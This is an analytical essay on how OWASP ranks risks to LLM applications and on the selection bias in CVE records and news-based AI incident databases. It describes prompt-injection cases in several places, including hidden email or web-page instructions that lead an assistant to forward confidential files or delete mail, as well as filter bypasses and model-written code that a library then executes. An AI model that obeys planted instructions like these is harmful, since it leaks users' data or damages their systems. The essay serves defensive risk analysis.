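# Ranking the vulnerabilities of language-model applications by real-world evidence, and selection bias in incident data

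## What is being ranked, and why expert opinion came first

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies now build LLMs into customer-service desks, search tools, programming aids and office software, and these products have security weaknesses that older software did not. No security team can work on all of them at once, so teams rely on ranked lists. The best known is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security. Its contributors ranked the risks by expert vote in 2023 and again for the 2025 edition. In the August 2026 edition, they added a collection of recorded incidents, which carries a quarter of the weight in the ranking.

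Evidence from real events is in some ways better than opinion. But the events that reach public databases are not a representative sample of the events that happen, so counting them can put the risks in the wrong order. How much anyone should trust such a count depends first on what kind of thing is being counted.

### An email assistant and its weaknesses

Suppose a small accountancy firm buys an email assistant that summarises incoming mail, looks things up in the firm's files, drafts replies and can send them. A language model does the reading and writing. The product also includes the developer's standing instructions to the model (the prompt), the store of client files, the tools for searching and sending, and the permissions that control which folders those tools can reach. An LLM application is the model and all these other parts together.

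A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could use to cause harm, whether or not anybody has. The firm's assistant has had one since it was installed, because it can send mail without a person's approval and its model can't reliably tell a client's message from an order hidden inside it.

A security researcher installs the same product on her own test account. She sends herself an email with a hidden instruction to forward the latest invoice, the assistant forwards it, and she publishes a write-up. This is a demonstration, which proves that an attack works but has no real victim. An incident is an event in which harm occurred or nearly occurred. If a stranger sends the same sort of email to the accountants and the assistant forwards a client's tax return, that is an incident, even if a bookkeeper spots the outgoing message and cancels it in time. Realised harm is narrower and includes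 only harm that a real party suffers outside a test. The client suffers realised harm if the tax return reaches the stranger.

Databases draw these distinctions differently. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed a standard form for reporting AI security incidents, and their definition covers events in which an AI system's security is "actually or potentially affected". They noted that this includes vulnerabilities and the results of red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), and that a stricter wording might be desirable later. Under that definition, a database of incidents could include both the researcher's test and the theft of the tax return. OWASP's collection may also mix the two kinds of event. OWASP (2026) described it as thousands of real-world incidents, but ReversingLabs reported that the project drew it from public vulnerability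 databases as well as from a database of harms. A record is any single database entry, whatever it describes, and a corpus is the set of records behind a count.

### The ten categories

OWASP ranks risk categories, each of which is a class of vulnerability. Prompt injection has come first in every edition. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the email it is summarising as one stream of text. Nothing in the stream reliably marks which words are instructions and which are material to work on, so an attacker who can get text in front of the model can try to give it instructions. The attacker can type them in directly (direct injection) or plant them in something the model will read later (indirect injection). OWASP (2023) gave the example of a web page with a hidden instruction to delete emails. When a user asks for a summary of the page, the assistant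 uses its mail plug-in to delete the user's messages.

The table lists all ten categories in their 2026 order. The definitions condense those in Respan (2026), a guide from a company that sells testing tools for LLM applications, and in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The earlier rankings come from Respan.

| 2026 | Category | What goes wrong | 2025 | 2023 |
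|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text that the model reads changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data gets out through answers, logs or calls to other programs | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The application has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job needs | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or component from outside contains a flaw or is not what its supplier claims | 3 | 5 |
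| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Somebody tampers with the data that a model learns from or looks up, or with the model itself | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Nothing caps the computing that users can trigger, so attackers can run up bills, stop the service or copy the model | 10 | 4, as model denial of service |
| 7 | Misinformation | The model gives a wrong but credible answer, and a person or program relies on it | 9 | 9, as overreliance |
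| 8 | Hidden context exposure | An outsider extracts instructions or other material that the application gives the model out of the user's sight | 7, as system prompt leakage | none |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The numerical index that finds documents for the model returns planted text or another customer's files | 8 | none |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Another program runs or displays the model's output without checking it | 5 | 2 |

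The categories overlap. In the case of the stolen tax return, the hidden instruction is prompt injection, and the assistant's ability to send mail unasked is excessive agency. Because the tax return was confidential, the event is also sensitive information disclosure. Anyone who has to file it under one heading must decide whether to classify by cause or by consequence, and that decision affects which category the incident counts toward.

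### What people do with the ranking

OWASP has no legal power, and its list is advice. But Respan pointed out that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline, and that it appears in the questionnaires suppliers must fill in before a sale. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, security teams use the list to test their systems, choose safeguards and document risk for auditors and boards. The 2026 edition has an appendix for compliance staff that maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) called this the most immediately useful structural change in the document. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that makes login software, told ReversingLabs that a developer working from the list should spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach.

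So a category's place on the list has consequences, but they differ from those of ranking a single flaw. A single flaw is in a particular product and version and can usually be repaired, so a team that ranks it is deciding what to patch this week. Nobody can patch a whole category such as prompt injection, but its rank guides a year's worth of testing and spending for applications that have little in common. Wherever excessive agency ranks, for example, it is much less of a concern for an assistant that can only draft replies than for the accountants' assistant.

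Editors can also change what a category covers. Model theft was its own category in 2023, ranked tenth, but OWASP later merged it into unbounded consumption. Insecure plug-in design was ranked seventh, and its contents are now split between excessive agency and supply chain. Respan reported that in 2026 the editors put several new kinds of attack into existing categories because adding thin new ones would have fragmented the list. That seems sensible for a document that people have to remember, but it means a category can gain incidents from one edition to the next simply because it has become broader.

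### The list of 2023

The first list began as a ChatGPT draft, according to a book chapter by the project's founder, Steve Wilson, O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. In the spring of 2023, Wilson found plenty of research on the security of AI in general but very little organised research on language models. He collected the available papers and blog posts, summarised them with ChatGPT, gave it some entries from OWASP's list for web applications as a pattern, and asked it for a draft Top 10. He then sent the draft to Jeff Williams, who had written the original web list, and Williams encouraged him without having been told that ChatGPT had produced most of it.

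Nearly 500 experts joined the OWASP project, more than 125 of them as active contributors, from AI companies, security firms, cloud providers, hardware makers and universities. They spent a month proposing vulnerabilities and wrote up 43 distinct threats. They cut these to ten through several rounds of voting, and a small team then refined each entry and released it for public review. The security firm DeepStrike dates the first version to August 2023, and OWASP published version 1.1 on 16 October.

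Nobody counted incidents, because there were almost none to count. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks had been purely theoretical when the project first made the list. The entry for prompt injection supports his account. Its twelve references are research papers, blog posts and technical pages, and judging by their titles, none reports an attack on an actual victim. Little had changed a year later. Bieringer and colleagues wrote that AI security incidents seemed not to occur widely, and their survey of nine databases, as of June 2024, found only one collection devoted to such incidents, which held 32.

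### The search for data in 2024

Wilson's team wanted a firmer basis for the next edition, partly because OWASP's other lists rely heavily on data. OWASP's *Data Gathering Methodology*, a public wiki page, stated the aim in its 18 January 2024 version: to understand and prioritise vulnerabilities in language models "based on real-world data". However, the project's data consisted largely of a file called categorized_papers.csv, which contained research papers sorted by a custom Python script.

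Such a file is useful as a map of the research. It is less useful as a guide to priorities, because the number of papers on an attack reflects how much it interests researchers and how easily they can study it. Anyone with a browser can try to trick a public chatbot and write up the result, but few academics can study a leak inside an accountancy firm. A ranking by number of papers would therefore have been another, indirect form of expert opinion.

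The project also surveyed practitioners, asking for their opinions on the current list and a ranking of areas to explore for the next one. Zimbres (2024), in *OWASP-Survey*, began publishing the code that prepared the survey's data on 2 February. In an interview that Malware News reposted, Wilson said that more than 100 people had responded and that about three-quarters of them were new to the project or just becoming active in it. Data privacy was the leading concern. Wilson was surprised that security people also asked for advice on safety and bias, which had not been part of their job before.

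In the same interview, Wilson explained why the usual data were of little help. Software security has a long-established public catalogue of flaws, known as CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), whose descriptions suit flaws that a program either has or lacks. His example was SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. Whether a program is open to this attack depends on whether it lets untrusted text into its database. Every language model is built to take in untrusted text, so its vulnerability is a matter of degree.

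In *Call for Data! Contribute Now to the Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, Guilherme Junior (2024) then asked companies and researchers to submit their own datasets between 20 May and 30 June, using a common template. Analysis was planned for July and the final list for 1 October. The new edition came out on 18 November 2024 as the 2025 list. According to Respan, the ranking was still based only on a community vote by practitioners who take part in the project, so any data submitted did not affect it. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project did not have "enough data for it to really weigh into the decision making" until the 2026 edition.

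### What experts see and what they miss

Those early votes were more than a stopgap, because experts can anticipate attacks that nobody has yet tried, which a count of past events would score at zero. Contributors put excessive agency on the list in 2023, when, as Jeremy London of Keeper Security recalled to ReversingLabs, most applications were simple chat windows or single-step tools. By 2026 programs that act on their own across many steps had become normal, and the category had climbed from eighth place to third. Experts can also draw on events that never became public. A consultant who cleaned up after a breach may be barred from discussing it but can still vote with it in mind. Wilson said one purpose of the survey was to hear about emerging risks "that may not be showing up in our data".

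The weaknesses come from the same source. People vote on what they have met and what they have read, and the voters had chosen to take part. Wilson remarked that many of the companies interested in the second version were new AI security start-ups. Even without any intent to promote their own products, people who work on prompt injection every day will see a lot of it. A hundred voters who follow the same few blogs also don't provide a hundred separate observations. Advait Patel, a security engineer who also contributes to OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners are worried about and focused on, which is not quite the same as what harms people.

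There is some evidence that the experts made mistakes, but it is far from a proper test of their judgment. Wilson said that prompt injection had at first seemed comparable to SQL injection, in that a careful developer could largely avoid it, but that this had proved false. The community had therefore identified the right problem but overestimated how easily developers could fix it. In 2026 the voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, while it ranked near the top in the incident corpus. The voters may have overlooked a common cause of harm, but it is equally possible that wrong answers get into databases more easily than other failures do. Nobody can tell which without a reliable count of what actually happened.

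The second possibility is a case of selection bias, which is error that arises because the cases in a corpus differ systematically from the cases that occurred. Suppose a town council wants to know which dogs bite most often and counts the bites treated at the local hospital. If Alsatian bites need stitches and terrier bites can be treated at home, terriers could bite three times as often and still come second in the hospital's figures. Ten more years of the same figures would make the council more confident in the wrong ranking. The accountants whose assistant forwarded a tax return have good reasons to repair it quietly and, where the law lets them, tell only the client. An airline passenger who gets an invented refund policy from a chatbot has every reason to post a screenshot, so a corpus built from news reports will tend to contain the passenger's case and miss the accountants'.

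## How a flaw becomes a public vulnerability record, and which flaws do not

Part of OWASP's corpus came from public vulnerability databases, which have different gaps from news reports. A news story usually starts with someone who was harmed or embarrassed, while a database entry starts with someone who found a weakness, often before anyone had exploited it. Whether the finding becomes a record depends on the kind of software affected and on who has to agree that the weakness counts as a vulnerability.

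### A flaw in an agent library

Langroid is an open-source library for building agents, which are programs that let a language model choose and carry out steps towards a goal. One of its agents answers questions about a set of documents. The model writes a plan that can include a calculation, which the library evaluates as code. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) opens with this agent as an example. An attacker can induce the model to write a malicious expression in place of the calculation. When the library evaluates it, the attacker may be able to run commands on the computer and take it over.

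Anyone can look for a flaw like this, because the code is public and researchers can run it on their own laptops. They may also be paid through a bug bounty, which is a standing offer of money for reports of flaws. Huntr, which Ma and colleagues described as the world's biggest bounty platform for AI, lists 230 open-source components as targets.

To get a CVE identifier for the flaw, she needs to go to a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation permitted to issue them. Many authorities are software suppliers, and others are open-source foundations, bounty providers or national response teams. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the authority whose remit fits best has the first opportunity to assign an identifier. This is often the supplier. If the supplier has no authority of its own, the request typically goes to MITRE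 (2026), the American non-profit that also acts as the program's secretariat.

The authority should issue an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product falls within its remit. The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Langroid's flaw clearly meets this definition, because a stranger who can run commands on a computer can damage all three. If the authority can't reach a clear decision, it should err on the side of issuing an identifier. If a flaw is already public and the authority refuses to issue one or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must judge the case and, if it finds a vulnerability, direct another authority to issue the identifier.

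The Langroid flaw is now CVE-2025-46725. Any CVE record must name at least one affected product, describe the flaw, give its type or cause, and link to a public source other than the record itself. The rules recommend labelling the type with an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of programming mistakes.

Other databases build on these records. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, lists every CVE, and NIST's analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to the ones they select. GitHub, which hosts the code of many open-source projects, organises its advisory database by package, the unit of software that a developer installs. Some of its advisories have no CVE identifier. OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities) gathers advisories from GitHub and other open-source communities into a common format.

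The same software can have a different number of records in each database. When Ma and colleagues looked up the 230 components on Huntr's list, they found 1,751 records in OSV, 1,489 in GitHub's database and 550 in the NVD. Flaws without a CVE would account for some of the gap. The search may also have missed some NVD records, because it matched component names against the NVD's product lists. NIST has had a backlog since early 2024, so many records may have had no product list to match.

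The CVE Program also has rules about what counts as one flaw. Products that contain the same faulty code share a single identifier, but when developers each make the same mistake in their own code, the authority should issue a separate identifier for each. A count of CVEs is therefore a poor measure of how many people are at risk. A serious flaw in a widely used library adds one to the total, while similar flaws in ten obscure programs add ten.

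### A flaw in the behaviour of a hosted model

Now suppose the accountants' email assistant runs entirely on its vendor's servers. A researcher finds wording that, when hidden in an email, reliably gets the model to treat the email as an instruction. No specific line of code is at fault. She reports the flaw to the vendor, which is also the numbering authority for its own products.

The vendor can't reject her report merely because the product is AI or runs in the cloud. The CVE Program forbids authorities to refuse solely because of the type of technology, and it has a tag for records about products that exist only as hosted services. But the report can still fail to become a public record at several points.

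The vendor may decide that it isn't a security flaw. OpenAI (2025), a numbering authority, excludes what it calls AI model safety vulnerabilities from its CVE policy and asks people to report them through other channels. These include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse), invented facts and ways round its content policies. The same policy does cover technical vulnerabilities that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality of data. Under a policy like this, the decision would depend largely on how the researcher framed her report. She could describe the same event as a model obeying the wrong text, which sounds like a behaviour problem, or as a tax return leaving the firm, which sounds like a security problem.

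Someone may also report a hidden instruction that gets past a vendor's filter, even though the filter catches most of them. The CVE rules advise the authorities that assign CVEs not to treat the bypass of "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or the vendor has implemented it wrongly. That is reasonable for spam filters, since otherwise every piece of spam that got through would deserve a CVE. The rule is harder to apply to prompt injection, because developers have no complete fix and rely heavily on imperfect defences, so an authority could use it to decline a great many reports.

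A flaw that a vendor confirms and fixes on its own servers may not get a CVE identifier. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve identifiers for server-side issues. It issues them for software that it distributes, including cases where users have to do something to resolve the problem. This is reasonable because customers mainly use a CVE to find out whether to install an update, and a server-side fix gives them nothing to install. The question is not entirely settled. Minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the program, show it planning to propose a 2025 conference panel on cloud vulnerabilities and "no-action CVEs". For somebody ranking risks, a flaw that needed no action from customers is still evidence of what goes wrong.

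The researcher could publish her findings and take the case to the supervising organisation. However, OpenAI asks reporters to keep details private while it works on a fix, and after the fix it may be hard for anyone else to check her claim. A vendor can withdraw an old version of a hosted model, whereas an old version of Langroid remains available to test. Many researchers may well accept the thanks or the bounty and take the case no further.

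Some flaws are even less likely to get a public record. Authorities should not issue CVEs for products that were never publicly available, which rules out CVEs for an assistant that a bank builds for its own staff. OpenAI's policy applies only to flaws discovered outside its standard internal security processes, so it excludes those its own testers find and fix during routine work.

Some databases are specifically for AI flaws, but they are small. The AI Vulnerability Database, run by a non-profit, accepts reports of flaws in models as well as in code. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities on the database's website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and noted that the database focuses on the development of AI systems and does not currently cover their use after release.

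### What the counts contain

Counts of LLM vulnerabilities vary widely. Fluency Security, a security company, searched the NVD for flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, excluding secondary tools, and found four for 2024, all of them prompt injection. Ma and colleagues listed an earlier dataset of 529 vulnerabilities from 75 LLM-related components in 2023 and 2024. These totals can both be correct because they cover different sets of flaws.

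After removing duplicates, Ma and colleagues had 2,888 vulnerabilities in Huntr's 230 components. Five security researchers reconstructed how an attacker would exploit each one and assessed whether the attack needed a language model to do anything. They judged 2,772 to be unrelated to LLMs. Another 75 were in LLM software but worked without any action by the model. Only 41, or 1.4%, needed the model, as the Langroid attack does.

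One attack that doesn't need the model exploits a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running language models. An attacker prepares a malicious model file, and the victim's computer runs the attacker's code while loading it, before the model produces any output. The flaw is serious, but programmers had the same problem with other kinds of file long before language models. The model was a necessary step in an even smaller proportion of the vulnerabilities in another dataset that the team examined (11 of 1,229).

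In 20 of the 41 cases, the model wrote code or an expression that the application then ran. In seven it wrote a harmful database query, and in another seven it chose a tool or supplied the tool's instructions. The remaining seven involved unsafe display or processing of its output. About half of the 41 were rated critical in severity, a larger share than in any of the datasets the team used for comparison. The team left out cases with too little evidence, so 41 may be an undercount. In every case the model's output reached other software and did damage there, so a chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice would not be on the list, however often it happened.

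Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, instead searched GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for keywords such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and got 295 matches. The most common weaknesses were ordinary ones, such as code injection, command injection (getting a program to pass an attacker's commands to the operating system) and careless loading of untrusted data. The team found no new type of coding mistake specific to LLMs. After discarding packages unrelated to LLMs, they took a random sample of 100 advisories and assigned each to one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list.

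| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 | OWASP rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 | 4 |
| Excessive agency | 20 | 3 |
| Prompt injection | 18 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | 2 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 | 6 |
| Improper output handling | 12 | 10 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 | 5 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | 9 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 | 8, as hidden context exposure |
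| Misinformation | 0 | 7 |

The column of advisories adds up to more than 100 because 37 of them fell into several categories. Supply chain probably leads partly because GitHub's advisories cover packages that developers install from elsewhere, so nearly any advisory can look like a supply-chain problem to whoever installs the package. Misinformation is harder to record because a wrong answer is not a defect in a package and there is no obvious place to file it, yet it came near the top of OWASP's incident corpus. Shifat and colleagues cautioned that their two zeros may reflect limits in reporting rather than an absence of risk.

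The choice of keywords also affects which flaws are counted. Of the 295 matching advisories, 35 affected packages unrelated to LLMs, and the team could remove those by hand. But they couldn't add relevant advisories that the search missed, such as one where the maintainer writes that a "chat feature" mishandles input and never mentions a model or a well-known framework. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, instead used a system of several AI agents to sort CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on the AI itself. This reduces the dependence on particular words, although the results then depend on the agents' judgment.

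### Where researchers look

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), launched in November 2024, is a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. A program that offers tools through it is called an MCP server. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) analysed 24 CVEs in MCP software and found them heavily concentrated in injection and access control. Many were command injection flaws.

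A type of flaw can make up a large share of the published CVEs for MCP servers while affecting a small share of the servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of servers in a public registry, found code patterns that suggest command injection in 152 of them, or about 1%. Nobody ran the servers to confirm that an attack would work, and a scan of this kind can also miss real flaws. Command injection is easier to get published than some other flaws because researchers have known how to look for it for decades, automatic tools can search for it, and few authorities would dispute that it is a vulnerability.

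Most MCP servers also get little attention. In the census, 7,156 servers had no stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, and the median server had one. A researcher who wants money or a reputation has more reason to examine a well-known library.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) built a testing program and ran it in July 2026 against 414 MCP servers that were live on the internet. It found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. If all 68 became public records, a chart of MCP flaws by month would jump that summer, even if the servers were no worse than in the spring. The mix of recorded flaws would also depend on his program, which tests for ten classes of vulnerability and would add no records of any other class.

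AI systems that find flaws are likely to make this effect larger. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies issue CVEs for the flaws they discover, on the grounds that they may find flaws faster than the existing process can absorb them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported that Jerry Gamblin of Cisco counted 48,171 CVEs of all kinds in 2025 and expected about 70,000 in 2026. According to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), participants said in July that they were spending more effort separating useful reports from noise. I expect automated searching to favour open-source code, which an AI system can read in full, over hosted services, which it can only probe from outside.

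### NIST's change of April 2026

The growing number of CVEs has already changed what the NVD contains. NIST (2026) reported in a notice of 15 April that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025. Its analysts added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind.

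NIST used to aim to analyse every CVE. It now prioritises those that meet certain criteria, including flaws in critical software and flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to have used. The NVD still lists the rest, but NIST marks them as lowest priority and does not schedule them for immediate analysis. NIST also moved backlogged CVEs from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has already given one. NIST acknowledged that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and users can email to request an analysis.

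A flaw in a small agent library could easily end up in the lowest category, where its record has only what the numbering authority supplied. A search like that of Ma and colleagues, which relies on the NVD's product lists, may not find the record. If the severity score is missing, anyone who weights flaws by severity has to leave the record out or guess the score. A score that is present may come from the supplier, who has an interest in a low one. A change in average severity after April 2026 might therefore reflect only a change in who does the scoring.

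Weakness labels have a similar problem. NIST's analysts often supplied them in the past, but the labels now depend more on the authority that publishes the record. Since August, the CVE rules have allowed an authority to publish a record without a type or cause if it can't yet determine one, as long as it adds one when it has enough information. Classifying an unlabelled record requires reading its description, and for a corpus of thousands, a program would probably have to do this.

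Even a complete set of labels would not identify every case of prompt injection. The CWE catalogue has an entry for it, CWE-1427, but indirect injection and jailbreaking may need a different label, according to guidance reproduced in *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Of the 18 prompt-injection advisories in the sample that Shifat and colleagues classified by hand, five had a label for command injection and four for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run a malicious script. Those labels correctly describe the faulty code, but they don't show that the attacker reached it through a language model.

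### Published flaws and actual attacks

A CVE count measures flaws that people have found and published, not attacks. For example, a bounty hunter found and reported a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, and GitLab's CVE record has the CWE-1427 label. In the copy of the record published by CIRCL, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rates the flaw's potential technical impact as "total" and gives its exploitation status as "none". The flaw is one case of prompt injection in a count of vulnerabilities, but on that assessment it would add nothing to a count of attacks.

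The error can also go the other way. Bieringer and colleagues pointed out that weaknesses in AI models are often well known, while nobody knows whether attackers exploit them in practice. The stranger who stole the tax return needed only an email and an assistant that would follow its instructions, so the theft could have happened without a CVE. CVE counts also don't reflect how often a flaw is exploited. The Langroid flaw would still be one CVE if criminals used it against a thousand companies.

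## How an event enters a news-based or community incident database, and which events do not

The other part of OWASP's corpus came from a database of harms. An event enters this kind of database when there is a public account of something going wrong, usually a news story, and a person or program classifies it as an AI incident. No one has to find a flaw in a product. The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor all depend on public accounts. They cover every kind of AI, including self-driving cars and face recognition, so failures of LLM applications make up only part of their contents.

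### The AI Incident Database

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a source, such as a news article, a court filing, a company's disclosure or, if nothing better exists, a social media post. An editor then decides whether the source describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's current rules. Editors need a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped to cause it, someone or something harmed or nearly harmed, and at least one source that supports all of this. To judge whether the AI helped to cause the harm, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Because the editors don't establish whether every allegation is true, they word the records cautiously.

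If a local newspaper reports that the accountants' email assistant forwarded a client's tax return to a stranger, the event is an incident under these rules. It still counts if a bookkeeper cancels the message in time, because someone outside the system prevented the harm. But if the assistant's own filter stops the message, the event usually doesn't qualify, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The database classifies a researcher's attack on her own test account as an "issue", a separate type of record for hazards that haven't yet led to a qualifying event.

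These rules are sensible for a record of harm, but they would admit incidents from some of OWASP's risk categories more easily than others. An outage doesn't count, however many users it affects, unless someone documents a serious consequence such as a large financial loss. The database would probably not record an attacker who exploits unbounded consumption to take a shop's chatbot offline for an afternoon, or one who extracts an application's hidden instructions and does nothing with them. An invented refund policy that costs an airline passenger money meets every condition. The rule about safeguards also affects trends, because better filters will reduce the number of incidents even if attackers try just as often.

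The AI Incident Database grew from fewer than 100 incidents in November 2020 to just over 400 in December 2022. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives a total of more than 750 incidents, with over 3,000 associated reports. By July 2026, the database's *About* page credited its three largest contributors with a combined 1,151 new incidents.

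Atherton and McGregor warned researchers against treating the collection as a census. They wrote that coverage depends on publicity, language, press freedom, access to legal documents and editors' time. They expected the collection to contain too many events from wealthy countries and prominent companies, and too few that happen inside private organisations.

### The AIAAIC Repository and the OECD monitor

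AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) describes its repository as an independent, open, public-interest initiative and publishes the entries in a spreadsheet and on a website. The repository had more than 1,000 entries, according to an undated notice on beSpacific's page *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*.

AIAAIC has a wider scope than the AI Incident Database because it includes "controversies". A public dispute over a school's plan to grade essays with AI could count as one before any pupil has received a wrong grade. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2023) compared the two collections' fields and listed a beginning and an end date for the AI Incident Database but only a year for AIAAIC. A year is enough for looking up past failures, but it can't show whether a kind of attack became more common between spring and autumn.

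The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) built a monitor that needs no submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the data come from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups that mention AI, about 1,000 a day, into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

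The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A published demonstration could therefore enter the monitor as a hazard if newspapers covered it, so a count of actual harm alone has to leave out hazards.

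The OECD gave the monitor's average intake as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put it at about 330 a month in 2025, close to the lower figure. Even the lower figure is several times the AI Incident Database's rate. The OECD acknowledged that the monitor probably captures only some of the incidents that happen, and that it does not verify the news reports itself. It is developing an open submission process and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

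### Which risks make the news

Human editors and automatic feeds both depend on a journalist deciding that a story is worth writing. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, measured which AI risks journalists write about. They searched a worldwide news index for articles published in English between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in six countries. After excluding press releases and news aggregators, they had 178,172 web addresses, from which they managed to download 31,252 articles. A language model found negative effects of AI in 12,385 of those articles and sorted the effects into seven broad categories of risk.

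Privacy and security, the category closest to the stolen tax return, was one of the two least covered of the seven. The other was people's over-reliance on AI and loss of control to it. Misinformation was more prominent in the news than in the expert literature, where it was the least mentioned of the seven. That is at least consistent with its high rank in OWASP's incident corpus and its low rank in the practitioners' vote.

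However, the study counted articles, and an article can describe a harm that happened, warn of one that might happen, or complain about a company. Privacy and security may get little coverage because breaches are dull to read about, kept quiet by victims, or rare. The shares of coverage can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show how much material will be available to an incident database on each topic.

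### Language and country

The same study shows how much the material depends on where the journalists work. The table covers four of the seven categories and gives the percentage of each country's articles that covered each one. One article could cover several categories.

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
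| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |

Malicious use ranks first in four of the countries, and economic, social and environmental harm ranks first in South Africa and the United States. A corpus built mainly from American news would therefore rank the top two categories in the opposite order from one built on British news. Nearly two-thirds of the articles in the study were American, so a single ranking of the whole sample would have largely reflected American coverage.

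Allaham and colleagues found statistically significant differences between countries for every category except privacy and security. Their tests treated each article as a separate observation, but many articles came from the same newsroom and reflected the same editor's interests, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears. The sample also excludes paywalled articles and everything in Hindi, Hebrew or Zulu. The true differences between national presses could be larger or smaller than those in the table.

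Coverage also varied with the outlet's political leaning. The team sorted 7,893 American articles by the leaning of the outlet, using ratings from a fact-checking website. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2% of those from left-leaning ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% and 24.9%, respectively.

The articles in that last category often described opposite complaints. Right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. A count of the category would add the two together. The comparison relies on few right-leaning articles, since only 5.8% of the American articles, or roughly 460, came from outlets with that rating.

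These categories are much broader than OWASP's, and nobody appears to have run the same comparison for prompt injection or excessive agency. But reports of those incidents reach a news-based corpus through the same newsrooms. An attack on a bank in Jakarta that only the Indonesian press covers is less likely to be recorded than the same attack in London.

### Who submits

Contributors found some of the AI Incident Database's early records by searching Google for keywords. They opened promising links in the first three pages of results and added the relevant ones, leaving out results that were hypothetical or academic or involved no real harm. If an event appeared only on later pages, someone had to find it another way for it to enter the database.

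By 2024, Paeth and colleagues had thanked 96 named people for submitting reports, which came from about 1,200 websites. But the work is very unevenly spread. Of the 1,151 new incidents credited to the three largest contributors in July 2026, 902 were credited to Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, 156 to anonymous submitters as a group, and 93 to Khoa Lam, a former data editor. Atherton is also one of the two people who decide which submissions become incidents.

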